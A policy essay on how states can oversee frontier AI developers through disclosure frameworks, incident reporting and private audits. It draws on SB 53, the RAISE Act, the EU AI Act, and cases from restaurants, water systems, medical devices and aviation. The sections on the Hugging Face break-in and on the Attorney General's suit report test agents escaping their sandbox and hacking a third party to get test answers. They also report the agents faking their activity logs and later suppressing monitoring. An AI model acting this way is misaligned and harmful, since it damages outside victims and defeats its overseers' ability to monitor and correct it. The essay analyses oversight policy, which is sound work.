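California's SB 53 largely avoids the problem of identifying who must disclose, because its heaviest duties fall on perhaps five to eight companies. Each of these large frontier developers must publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks, which capabilities trigger stronger precautions, and how it protects its unreleased models from theft. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish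 a report summarising its catastrophic risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

An official with no access to the company can check a fair amount of this, including whether the documents exist, what dates they carry, and whether they cover the required subjects. The official can also compare the promises in the framework with the account in the model's report. At a week per company, the work would take one person at most eight weeks a year.

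An outsider cannot tell from a company's disclosures whether it ran the tests it describes, whether the testers had enough time, whether they tested the released version, or how employees use a more capable model that the company has not released. Companies may also redact their documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Readers can therefore tell that something is missing, unlike visitors to an employer's website in New York City.

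Critics of SB 53 object that the law does not provide for systematic verification of the frameworks. An earlier draft would have required large developers to hire independent auditors from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill. The state may therefore learn of a broken promise only from an employee or from the company's own documents.

Supporters reply that publication makes the promises enforceable. A company could abandon a voluntary commitment without breaking any law written to enforce it, whereas under SB 53 the Attorney General can sue a large developer that does not follow its own framework. This helps an office with little technical skill, because its lawyers have to prove only that the company did not do what it promised, not that a model was dangerous or that the framework was unwise.

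The reply is weak because the company writes the promise. It can promise that "two outside teams will test every model for four weeks before release," which is easy to check and easy to break, or that it "will carry out appropriate testing," which is almost impossible to break. A company's lawyers will prefer the vaguer sentence if a violation can cost up to $1 million, and under the law no agency approves the wording. A developer can also lower its standards without breaking the law by publishing a new framework and explaining the change, though it may face criticism.

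In an early dispute over such wording, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had released its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity capabilities. OpenAI said that the framework required those safeguards only when a model could also act autonomously over long periods, and that it was confident it had complied. The Midas Project could raise the question without inspectors or a subpoena because it could compare two public documents. Settling the question requires deciding what an ambiguous sentence means and what the model can do, and OpenAI has most of the evidence on both.

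### Where disclosure changed conduct

The best-known success story for disclosure comes from restaurants. In January 1998 Los Angeles County began issuing letter-grade cards for restaurants to display in their windows. Inspectors had scored kitchens for years, but few diners saw the scores. The economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) that after the change, inspection scores rose and restaurants' revenue became more sensitive to their hygiene. They also compared hospital admissions for food-borne illness in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California from 1995 to 1999, and estimated that the cards had reduced admissions by 20 percent.

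Daniel Ho, who ran the peer-review trial with food inspectors in King County, has challenged this evidence twice. In *Fudging the Nudge* (2012) he examined more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten places. Grades gave diners little to act on in San Diego and New York City, because nearly every San Diego restaurant had an A and a good score in New York did little to predict how clean the same restaurant would be at a later inspection.

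Ho's second challenge concerned the fall in hospital admissions. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), he, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined the Los Angeles case with more hospital data and new data on reported diseases. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California before the county introduced its grade cards, so illness was bound to fall afterwards with or without them. When they applied the original method to other Southern Californian counties that had not changed their grading, it produced the same apparent effect. This is strong evidence that the cards did not cause the 20 percent fall. The criticism does not undermine the rise in inspection scores, but that rise is weaker evidence of cleaner kitchens than it appears, because inspectors knew that a point or two could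 decide a restaurant's grade.

The evidence on drinking water is better. Since the late 1990s, federal rules have required water systems to send customers an annual report on the contaminants they found and the standards they violated. Systems that serve 10,000 people or more must deliver the report directly, while smaller ones may be able to use cheaper methods, such as printing it in a newspaper. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead used this difference in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (2008), which followed 517 Massachusetts water systems from 1990 to 2003. They estimated that the duty to mail reports led the larger systems to reduce total violations by 30 to 44 percent and the more serious health violations by 40 to 57 percent.

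The estimate depends on the assumption that large and small systems would otherwise have followed similar paths. It also relies on recorded violations, and the federal checks of 14 states in 2009 found that many violations are never recorded. A manager who must report every violation to every household has one more reason not to record it. Even so, changes in record-keeping alone are unlikely to explain an effect this large. The effect is surprising because households cannot switch to another water company. The pressure presumably came from embarrassment and angry calls to local officials, so disclosure can work even where customers have no alternative.

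In both programmes, the authorities already had a list of the restaurants or water systems that had to disclose. These businesses disclosed a measurement made under public rules, such as an inspector's score or a laboratory result set against a legal limit, and could not choose the measure themselves. The information reached people who were not looking for it, at the restaurant door or in the post, and the businesses had reason to care what those people thought. San Diego shows that these conditions are not enough if the measurement does not distinguish good kitchens from bad ones.

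SB 53 covers few companies, and the readers of their disclosures include researchers, journalists and competitors who can understand a technical document and have reasons to look for faults. But the developers largely choose what to measure and how to describe it. Some publish numerical test results that outsiders can compare across models, though test conditions often differ.

Local Law 144 provides a standard measure, the impact ratio, and little else. The Cornell students often ran out of time without finding an audit report, after clicking through 19 pages on average, and only 31 percent of the documents they identified as audit reports were audit reports. None of the reports explained enough to help a job seeker decide whether to apply. An applicant who finds a report and dislikes it can ask for a different selection process, but the employer may refuse unless another law, such as one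 on disability, requires it to agree. The applicant can then avoid the process only by giving up the job, which is harder than choosing another restaurant after seeing a C hygiene grade in the window.

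## Incident reporting rules

An incident reporting rule requires companies to tell an authority about specified harmful or dangerous events within a set time. Missing incident reports are harder to detect than missing safety frameworks. California requires large developers to have a framework whether or not anything has gone wrong, so officials can tell when one is overdue, but they have no list of incidents to compare with the reports they receive. If a year passes without reports, it may have been a safe year, or companies may have decided that the law did not cover the incidents they saw.

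California's rule took effect in January 2026. Within seven months, AI models that OpenAI was testing had broken into another company's computers, and the state said that OpenAI had not been required to report the break-in.

### From an event to a lesson

Someone inside the company first has to notice that a model has done something nobody asked for. This takes monitoring software and people who read its alerts. The company employs those people, so extra staff at the agency don't improve detection unless the agency can demand better monitoring. SB 53 only requires large developers to describe how they manage the risk of a model evading oversight, and to do what they describe. Its 15-day reporting limit starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that is slow to notice an incident also has longer to report it.

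The company's lawyers and safety staff then decide whether the event meets the legal definition. If they decide it doesn't, the agency never learns that they considered it. An agency can narrow this discretion by publishing worked examples and answering companies' questions, which might take two or three people who understand both the statute and the models.

Filing is easier, since a developer can answer in a paragraph. Under the statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, the Cal OES form must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. Warnings of imminent danger go to whichever police or safety agency suits the incident, so the first official to read one may be a duty officer who knows nothing about AI.

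Sorting the reports takes more skill, because the reader has to notice what a careful lawyer has left out. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) treats the sorting of incident information as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. Michael Chen, who helped write that study, has since joined Cal OES, so the agency has at least one specialist. But SB 53's reporting section gives Cal OES no express power to demand answers if he has questions about a report. New York's office will be able to require follow-up reports, according to PolicyRisk, and that power may be more useful than the state's shorter deadline.

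Only the Attorney General can seek penalties, so a case can also stop if Cal OES does not pass on a report. The agency "may" share reports with other authorities, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. From January 2027 it must also send the governor and the legislature a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies. With only five to eight large developers, readers could often guess which one lost control of a model. A cautious agency may therefore omit details that would help other developers avoid the same failure.

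### What counts as an incident

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm. The first is death or injury after unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The second is death or injury after a loss of control of a model. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The fourth, which requires no harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

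New York copied most of California's rules. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the two states define catastrophic risk identically, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the same deception clause. The main difference is the reporting deadline, which is 72 hours in New York and fifteen days in California. New York's 72 hours start when a developer determines, or reasonably believes, that an incident has occurred, so a company cannot postpone the deadline by leaving an internal inquiry unfinished. A report written in three days will contain less than one written in fifteen, but both states let developers amend their reports later.

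The European definition is wider. It includes serious harm to property or the environment and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so it could cover a discriminatory hiring tool. Neither American state law covers such a tool. The European duties for hiring tools begin only in December 2027.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | AI Act: high-risk systems | AI Act: general-purpose models with systemic risk |
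|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death, injury or catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer | Closely follows SB 53 | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | Same definition of a serious incident |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 15 days from awareness; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of infrastructure | "Without undue delay" |
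| Recipient | Cal OES | Office in the Department of Financial Services | National market surveillance authority | AI Office |
| Penalty for not reporting | Up to $1 million, large developers only | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only | Set under national rules | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

Many governments have created reporting duties without stating a penalty for breaking them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) surveys places that host no frontier developer, counting the EU as a single jurisdiction. Of the 27 reporting provisions it examines, 19 state no consequence for failing to report. A general penalty clause elsewhere in the same law may cover some of these. But only 22 percent of all the provisions in the survey are in binding law, so many of the reporting duties probably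 carry no penalty at all, and hiring more staff would not change that.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face runs a website where companies and researchers share AI models and data. On 16 July 2026 it disclosed that an intruder had carried out more than 17,000 automated actions in its systems within hours. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. OpenAI announced on 21 July that the intruder was its own software.

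OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking so that it could accurately measure how well they hack. The models were supposed to stay inside an isolated test environment, but they found a way onto the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and, without being told to attack a real company, broke in to get them.

Accounts differ on how many models took part. OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, while KQED cites a Bloomberg report of three. Many copies of these models ran at once as separate agents. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 of them found a message board where agents left notes for one another, and that 700 joined the attack.

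Most of this detail comes from OpenAI and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, which investigated with the company's permission. Their report, published in late August, found that the agents had also faked parts of their own activity logs. OpenAI limited the inquiry to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the problem, both of which a state investigator would have wanted to know.

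At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson added that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar break-outs within days of OpenAI's announcement, and SB 53 did not cover those either. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

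OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI defined these narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This definition would have covered the Hugging Face incident, but probably not one that month in which another OpenAI model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a public code-sharing site, because no other organisation's confidential information was at risk.

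The proposal would also have costs for OpenAI's competitors. Darren Kimura, a technology executive cited in *OpenAI asks for more regulation after its own cybersecurity incident* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), said smaller rivals may struggle to afford such safeguards. He may be right, but the rule could still be useful even if OpenAI proposed it for selfish reasons.

### The Attorney General's suit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI in response to a series of incidents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026). Attorneys general elsewhere also pressed OpenAI for information. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* presents the breach as evidence that the company had failed to test its technology responsibly.

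California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued on 16 November, 118 days after OpenAI's announcement. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) lists the defendants as the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. Bonta's central claim, set out in his office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), is that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

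The suit relies on older laws that are not specific to AI. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, names California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unfair, unlawful and deceptive business practices, and its public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers the community. If OpenAI owed no incident report, Bonta could not seek SB 53's penalty for failing to file one. He could still have claimed under SB 53 that OpenAI broke its own safety framework or made misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* provides only for a civil penalty.

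The older laws let a judge do more. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Bonta also seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant. At that rate, 400 violations would equal one maximum penalty under SB 53, but a court may count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson in a case over pelvic implants, partly on this basis.

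The complaint alleges that OpenAI officials told Bonta's office that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public material, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory has identified the same problem, that it had published its own technical report and an independent one, and that it had worked constructively with Bonta's office. No court has ruled on these claims.

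### Definition or staff

More staff at Cal OES would not have produced a report if the law did not require one. The break-in caused no deaths, injuries or catastrophe, so it fell outside the three kinds of incident that require harm. Legislators chose that limit, and according to a California Assembly analysis, late amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that actually result in harm. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. He was running for Congress when he said so, and nobody can now test the claim.

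The deception clause is less clear. In the California Legislature's text of SB 53, the exclusion for evaluations applies only to this clause, and only to a test "designed to elicit this behavior". That is narrower than KQED's account, which says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack, so if agents faked their logs to hide from the company's monitors, they arguably deceived their developer in a test meant to measure something else.

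The clause would then apply if the episode showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, which competent people could dispute. An attack that 700 agents carried out together is some evidence of a capacity for much greater damage. But Hugging Face stopped it alone, and the agents were trying to get the answers to a test. Judging this takes technical staff with access to the logs. Snow gave the state's view at least two weeks before METR and Redwood published their findings about the faked logs, and his office had no express power to demand the originals. With better staffing, Cal OES might have questioned its first answer, but it would also have needed the evidence.

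A later discovery may fit the deception clause better. According to Boone, OpenAI reported in October that agents deployed inside the company, outside any evaluation, had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Because SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests, outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI treated this as a critical safety incident.

The Attorney General's experience is weak evidence of a staff shortage. His office investigated, issued subpoenas and sued within four months, which is fast for a case this complex. It had trouble getting OpenAI to answer in full. More lawyers might have helped by going to court sooner, but a duty to report all 80 losses of control as they occurred would have helped more, because the state would have had reports of most of them before it opened an investigation.

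The EU's wording might have led to an earlier report of the break-in. The EU's definition of a serious incident requires harm or a breach of fundamental-rights law, but developers that sign its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models within five days.

### Deaths in custody

A clearer definition does not guarantee reports. Under the Death in Custody Reporting Act, states that receive certain federal police grants must tell the Department of Justice each quarter about everyone who dies in prison, in jail or during an arrest. The states depend on local sheriffs and police chiefs for much of this information. A death is about as clear a reportable event as a legislature could choose, and most of the people who must report it work for the government.

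A Senate subcommittee, working with GAO, compared the reports for fiscal year 2021 with state websites and a public database. In September 2022 it announced that the department's records were missing at least 990 deaths, 341 of them in prisons and 649 during arrests. Of the records the department did receive, 70 percent lacked at least one required item. The department may cut a state's grant by up to 10 percent for failing to report, but it had not done so by then. A cut would also hurt the state more than the sheriff who failed to report, and many states have little power over elected sheriffs.

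The department's statistics office had earlier collected the data directly from jails and prisons, and nearly all of them responded. Results worsened after the department made state agencies responsible for collecting reports from local ones. Ireland could have a similar problem, because each of its 15 market surveillance authorities will handle some reports and someone else will have to combine them.

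The investigators found the missing deaths without inspecting any jails, because other people had already published them. An AI regulator could similarly compare public accounts of incidents with the reports that companies file. Schwab and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database, which collects public accounts of harm from AI, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. At an hour each, one person could check all 362 against the agency's files in about nine weeks. This would show whether companies report even the incidents that newspapers cover, but it would not reveal incidents that companies had kept secret.

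### Two million device reports

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the opposite problem. Manufacturers must tell it when a medical device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, and also when a device malfunctions in a way that could cause one if it happened again. The agency receives more than two million reports a year. Reading each for ten minutes would take

2,000,000 × 10 / 60 ≈ 333,000 hours

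or about 208 people, before anyone telephoned a hospital. Software can do much of the first sorting, though it cannot supply facts that the manufacturer left out.

Many of the reports are late. In *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers to the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025), Everhart and colleagues found that, of about 4.4 million reports, 71 percent arrived within the required 30 days and about 9 percent took more than six months. Most of the rest had missing or invalid dates, so nobody could tell whether they were late. An agency that struggles to read its reports is unlikely to follow up on many of the late ones.

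The FDA once reduced its reviewers' workload by letting some device manufacturers file summaries of familiar problems. In 2019 the journalist Christina Jewett revealed in Kaiser Health News that at least 1.1 million incidents since 2016 had gone into a database closed to the public. Surgeons who searched the open database for a device's record would have found only a fraction of its failures. The FDA ended the programme that year and released the data. Summaries may well have been a sensible way to save reviewers' time, but because they were secret, people outside the agency could not spot problems that the reviewers missed.

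### Why pilots report their own mistakes

In December 1974 an airliner struck a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn those of other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the collection of reports in 1976. Its staff remove names before sharing what they learn, and the FAA does not use the reports for enforcement, except those about accidents and crimes. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can also usually avoid the penalty if the FAA learns of it another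 way. In the theory of self-reporting, violators need a reduced penalty as a reason to come forward, and here the reduction is close to 100 percent.

People now file more than 100,000 reports a year, and at least two analysts read each one. The programme shows that people will volunteer information about near misses when they have something to gain. The reports are a poor guide to how often near misses happen, since nobody knows how many pilots don't report them.

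SB 53 keeps incident reports out of public files but does not give companies immunity. Cal OES may share the reports with other authorities, including those that bring cases. Full immunity would be a bad policy for serious harm, because a company could erase its liability by reporting the incident. Immunity makes more sense for near misses, which companies do not currently have to report. A body without enforcement powers could collect those reports, as NASA does for aviation, though it would need staff who can understand what happened inside a developer's network.

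### The unfinished cyber rule

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 could have given the United States another way to learn about the Hugging Face attack. It requires organisations in important sectors to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. Because the victim files the report, there is less incentive to hide the incident. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion five days before OpenAI did. A victim can also report an attack without knowing that an AI model carried it out.

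These duties do not take effect until the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) completes a rule that defines who must report and which incidents count. Its 2024 proposal would cover more than 316,000 organisations, and CISA expected about 210,000 reports through 2033. CISA missed the statutory deadline of October 2025 for the final rule and reset its target to May 2026, more than four years after the law passed. Companies' objections that the proposal covered too many organisations and duplicated other reporting duties contributed to the delay. CISA also lost about a third of its workforce in 2025, which can only have made the rule harder to finish and the reports harder to handle.

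SB 53 allows Cal OES to accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting standard in place of its own, even if the federal standard does not require any report to California. CISA's rule is an unlikely candidate because it concerns the victims of attacks more than the developers of AI models. If Cal OES accepted a federal substitute, the state would save some work but would depend on the federal government to pass on the reports.

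### How broad a trigger a small office can handle

The work that reports create depends on their number R, the hours t needed to sort each one, the share s that needs a closer look, and the hours h that a closer look takes:

hours = R × (t + s × h)

If sorting a report takes two hours and one report in ten needs 40 hours of follow-up, each report takes six hours on average. If each of five to eight large developers lost control of a model in testing 80 times a year, the office would receive 400 to 640 reports and need 2,400 to 3,840 hours, or about 1.5 to 2.4 full-time staff. A small office could manage that, and it would have learned of the problems at OpenAI long before November.

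A slightly broader trigger could overwhelm the same office. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents against real systems and people in ten evaluation runs, according to Schwab and colleagues. If eight developers each did 1,000 comparable runs a year and had to report every such action, the office would receive 15,200 reports and need 57 people. The true number could be far lower, because most evaluations do not give a model such opportunities. Still, two similar-sounding definitions could create workloads that differ more than twentyfold.

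Reporting rules for deployers reach the limit of the agency's capacity sooner. If 5 percent of the 20,000 employers in the hypothetical city each reported one suspected case of discrimination by hiring software a year, handling those 1,000 reports would occupy almost four of the agency's five staff. This estimate is optimistic, because establishing discrimination usually takes much longer than 40 hours.

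Because there are so few developers, an AI office can require them to report more incidents than SB 53 does, as long as it does not demand a separate report for each one. Developers could report quickly when a model reaches an outside organisation's systems or disables monitoring, and list contained escapes in the summaries they already send every three months. Gomez and colleagues, cited by Schwab and colleagues, found that neither SB 53 nor the AI Act has a way to add up related incidents that are individually too small to report. Comparing the quarterly lists would help with this. A single contained escape may mean little, but if a company's list grows from three to thirty in a quarter, even an official without a background in machine learning can see that the company should explain the increase.

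## Audits and independent verification

An office that receives a developer's quarterly list of incidents cannot tell whether the list is complete, but an auditor can check. Under an audit mandate, the company hires the auditor, so the number of checks no longer depends on how many inspectors the state can afford. California passed two laws in September 2026 to prepare for private auditing of AI, and New York City has required bias audits of hiring software since 2023.

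Some of the work stays with the state. It has to decide what auditors must measure and who is qualified to measure it. It has to repeat some of their work, because otherwise it cannot tell a careful audit from an invented one, and it has to act when an audit reveals a violation. The hypothetical city with 20,000 employers would need 500 inspectors to review them all. If private auditors did these 40-hour reviews and the city repeated 2 percent of them, it would need

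400 × 40 / 1,600 = 10 inspectors

Employers would pay for the rest. The saving is large, but the city still has to employ those ten people, because without them it would be relying on auditors it never checks.

New York City's rule specifies what auditors must calculate and bars auditors who helped develop or use the tool, or who have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. But the city does not license auditors or collect their reports, so anyone who wanted to know the law's results had to search for the reports. When the city reviewed audits that employers had posted, it found little wrong.

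### What 116 bias audits contained

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, tried to find every bias audit published under Local Law 144 between July 2023 and early November 2024. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching employers' career pages, job descriptions and privacy policies, as well as auditors' sites. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one type of job as one audit. Eleven auditing firms produced the reports, and three of those firms produced more than half. About 2 percent of the Fortune 500, or some ten companies, had published an audit.

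Some audits disappeared during the search because employers often posted the new year's audit at the same web address as the old one. The researchers began saving permanent copies, but they still had to drop one report that its publisher removed before they could verify their data. Of the 25 reports they found for 2023, only 13 had a successor in 2024. The other employers may have missed the yearly deadline or stopped using the software.

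Much of the content was missing as well. The law requires employers to disclose when they first used the tool, but the researchers could not find that date in 86 percent of the audits. In 62 percent, they could not tell which job the tool was used for, although the law does not require employers to name it. In 83 percent, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some of the applicants the software had assessed, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered the rest.

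Auditors leave these people out of the calculation, which can hide a disparity. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so that the impact ratio for women is 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.90. Another 20 applicants did not state their sex. If a group has n known applicants, of whom the tool selected s, and x applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between

s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

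If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for women would fall to 45 / 120 = 37.5 percent and the impact ratio to 0.75, below the 0.8 threshold. If the tool selected them all, the ratio would rise to 1.08. Gerchick and colleagues applied these bounds to the published audits and found that 70 percent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8.

That figure is an extreme case, since the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that the unknown applicants were distributed like the known ones, the share fell to 28 percent, which is still high for documents that employers cite as evidence of fairness. Under that assumption, ten of the 20 in the example would be women, and the ratio could fall no lower than 0.82.

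In 53 percent of the published audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8, and all of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together. This is compatible with the very small share of low ratios that the Cornell students found in 2023, because one audit can contain more than 20 ratios and a single low ratio puts it in the 53 percent.

Comparing audits with one another was even harder. Under the city's definition, no impact ratio should exceed one, yet 54 percent of the audits had at least one that did. Auditors differed on which groups to include when they identified the one with the highest selection rate. An agency that collected results on a standard form could have caught these ratios automatically, without staff who understand hiring software.

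The choice of data is a more serious problem. Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, but the law lets an auditor combine records from several employers. An employer can therefore post an audit that contains little or no data about its own hiring. Gerchick and colleagues found that JetBlue, Pfizer and other companies seemed to have posted results from the same analysis without disclosing this. Another 16 percent of reports used test data. In one case the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the audit did not test the tool.

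A reader of a published audit could learn that an auditor had calculated statistics for a named product, and sometimes that one group did worse than another, but applicants to a company could rarely learn how its software had treated people like them. One auditing firm gave tools a "pass" on various standards, even in audits that lacked demographic data for most applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that firm recorded a failure. The firm may be lenient, or its clients may not publish audits they fail.

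Most of these defects do not break the law. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit audits to the enforcing agency, which would publish them in one place, and that employers keep old versions online in a machine-readable format. A small agency could run such a collection cheaply. The collection would also give the agency a list of auditors' work, which it needs to supervise them.

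### The Gujarat experiment

A central collection would not stop an auditor from recording a false number. The best evidence on how to prevent that comes from a pollution control experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

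Since the 1990s, under a court order, Gujarat had required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. The state pollution board certified the auditors and could ban those who reported falsely. It could also close a plant or have its electricity cut off. But each plant chose its own auditor, negotiated the fee and paid it. An auditor who reported high emissions could expect to lose the client, and competition had pushed some fees below the apparent cost of taking the readings.

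The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system, and the others continued as before. Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, whereas plants had previously chosen their own. The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to pay for proper measurements. Technical staff from engineering colleges then revisited a random sample of plants and repeated the readings at the same chimneys and outlets. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat readings.

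Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, fine solid matter in smoke. Independent measurements put the true share at 59 percent. The false readings clustered just under the legal limit, as one would expect if auditors were choosing plausible passing numbers, perhaps without visiting the plants.

Auditors in the new system were about 80 percent less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was not. The plants then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other group, and most of the reduction came from the plants with the highest emissions. Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report because the board reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

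During the same period, some auditors inspected both plants assigned to them by lottery and plants that had hired them. They reported more truthfully about the assigned plants. Their honesty therefore depended more on who was paying them than on their character, and a regulator that only screened auditors for good character would have admitted the same people and received the same false reports.

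The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how well random assignment would work without the central pool, or how well either would work without the repeat checks. The pollution board adopted random assignment across the state in 2015. A separate experiment in Gujarat tested the effect of more visits by the board's own inspectors.

The parts of the package differ greatly in how many public staff they need. A lottery needs a list of auditors, a list of plants and someone to run a spreadsheet. A central pool needs a legal power to charge companies and a small accounts office. The repeat checks need people who can do the auditor's job, and acting on the results needs lawyers and a willingness to use them. An agency can save money on the checks by concentrating on auditors instead of the companies they audit. The five-person city agency, which can complete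 200 reviews a year, would reach only 1 percent of employers. If the same 11 auditing firms did all the city's audits, it could repeat 18 from each. A firm that falsified one audit in six would then face a

1 − (5/6)¹⁸ ≈ 96 percent

chance that at least one repeat check would land on a false report. Losing the right to audit is also a heavier penalty than any fine under Local Law 144. The advantage shrinks as the market grows, since 11 firms could not audit 20,000 employers. With 100 firms, the agency could check two audits from each, and the chance would fall to about 31 percent.

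Repeating a bias audit is in some ways easier than repeating a smoke reading, because hiring records the auditor has kept do not change between visits. Repeating a safety evaluation of a frontier model is harder, because two competent teams can give the same model different tests, or run the same test with different tools, and honestly reach different conclusions. Repeat checks work best where there is an agreed measurement, and there mostly isn't one yet for catastrophic risk.

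### When certifiers run short

Governments that turn to private auditors assume that enough of them exist, as the European Union did with medical devices. A manufacturer cannot sell a pacemaker or hip implant in the EU without a certificate from a notified body, a private or semi-public organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body.

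The weakness of this system became clear in 2010, when French regulators discovered that the company Poly Implant Prothèse had filled breast implants with industrial silicone. A German notified body had certified the company's quality system for years. The EU responded with a law that required more clinical evidence from manufacturers and made every notified body reapply for approval. National authorities and the European Commission assess each application jointly, which has often taken well over a year.

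The new law applied from May 2021, and manufacturers had until May 2024 to replace their old certificates. By October 2022, according to the Commission's proposal to extend that deadline, notified bodies had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates. About 22,800 old certificates were due to expire by the deadline, about 17,000 of them in the five months before it. The EU's 36 notified bodies expected to have issued about 7,000 new certificates by May 2024, less than a third of the number expiring, although one new certificate may replace more than one old one.

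Hospitals risked losing devices that nobody had found unsafe. In March 2023 the EU extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 for the highest-risk devices and the end of 2028 for the others, provided the manufacturer applied to a notified body by May 2024. By 2025 the number of notified bodies had risen to about 50.

Manufacturers also contributed to the problem, since many applied late or sent incomplete files. But the shortage of private certifiers arose partly from a shortage of public officials, who had to assess each certifier before it could start work. The EU also had to choose between admitting certifiers strictly and admitting them quickly. Strict rules removed weak certifiers when demand for certificates was about to rise.

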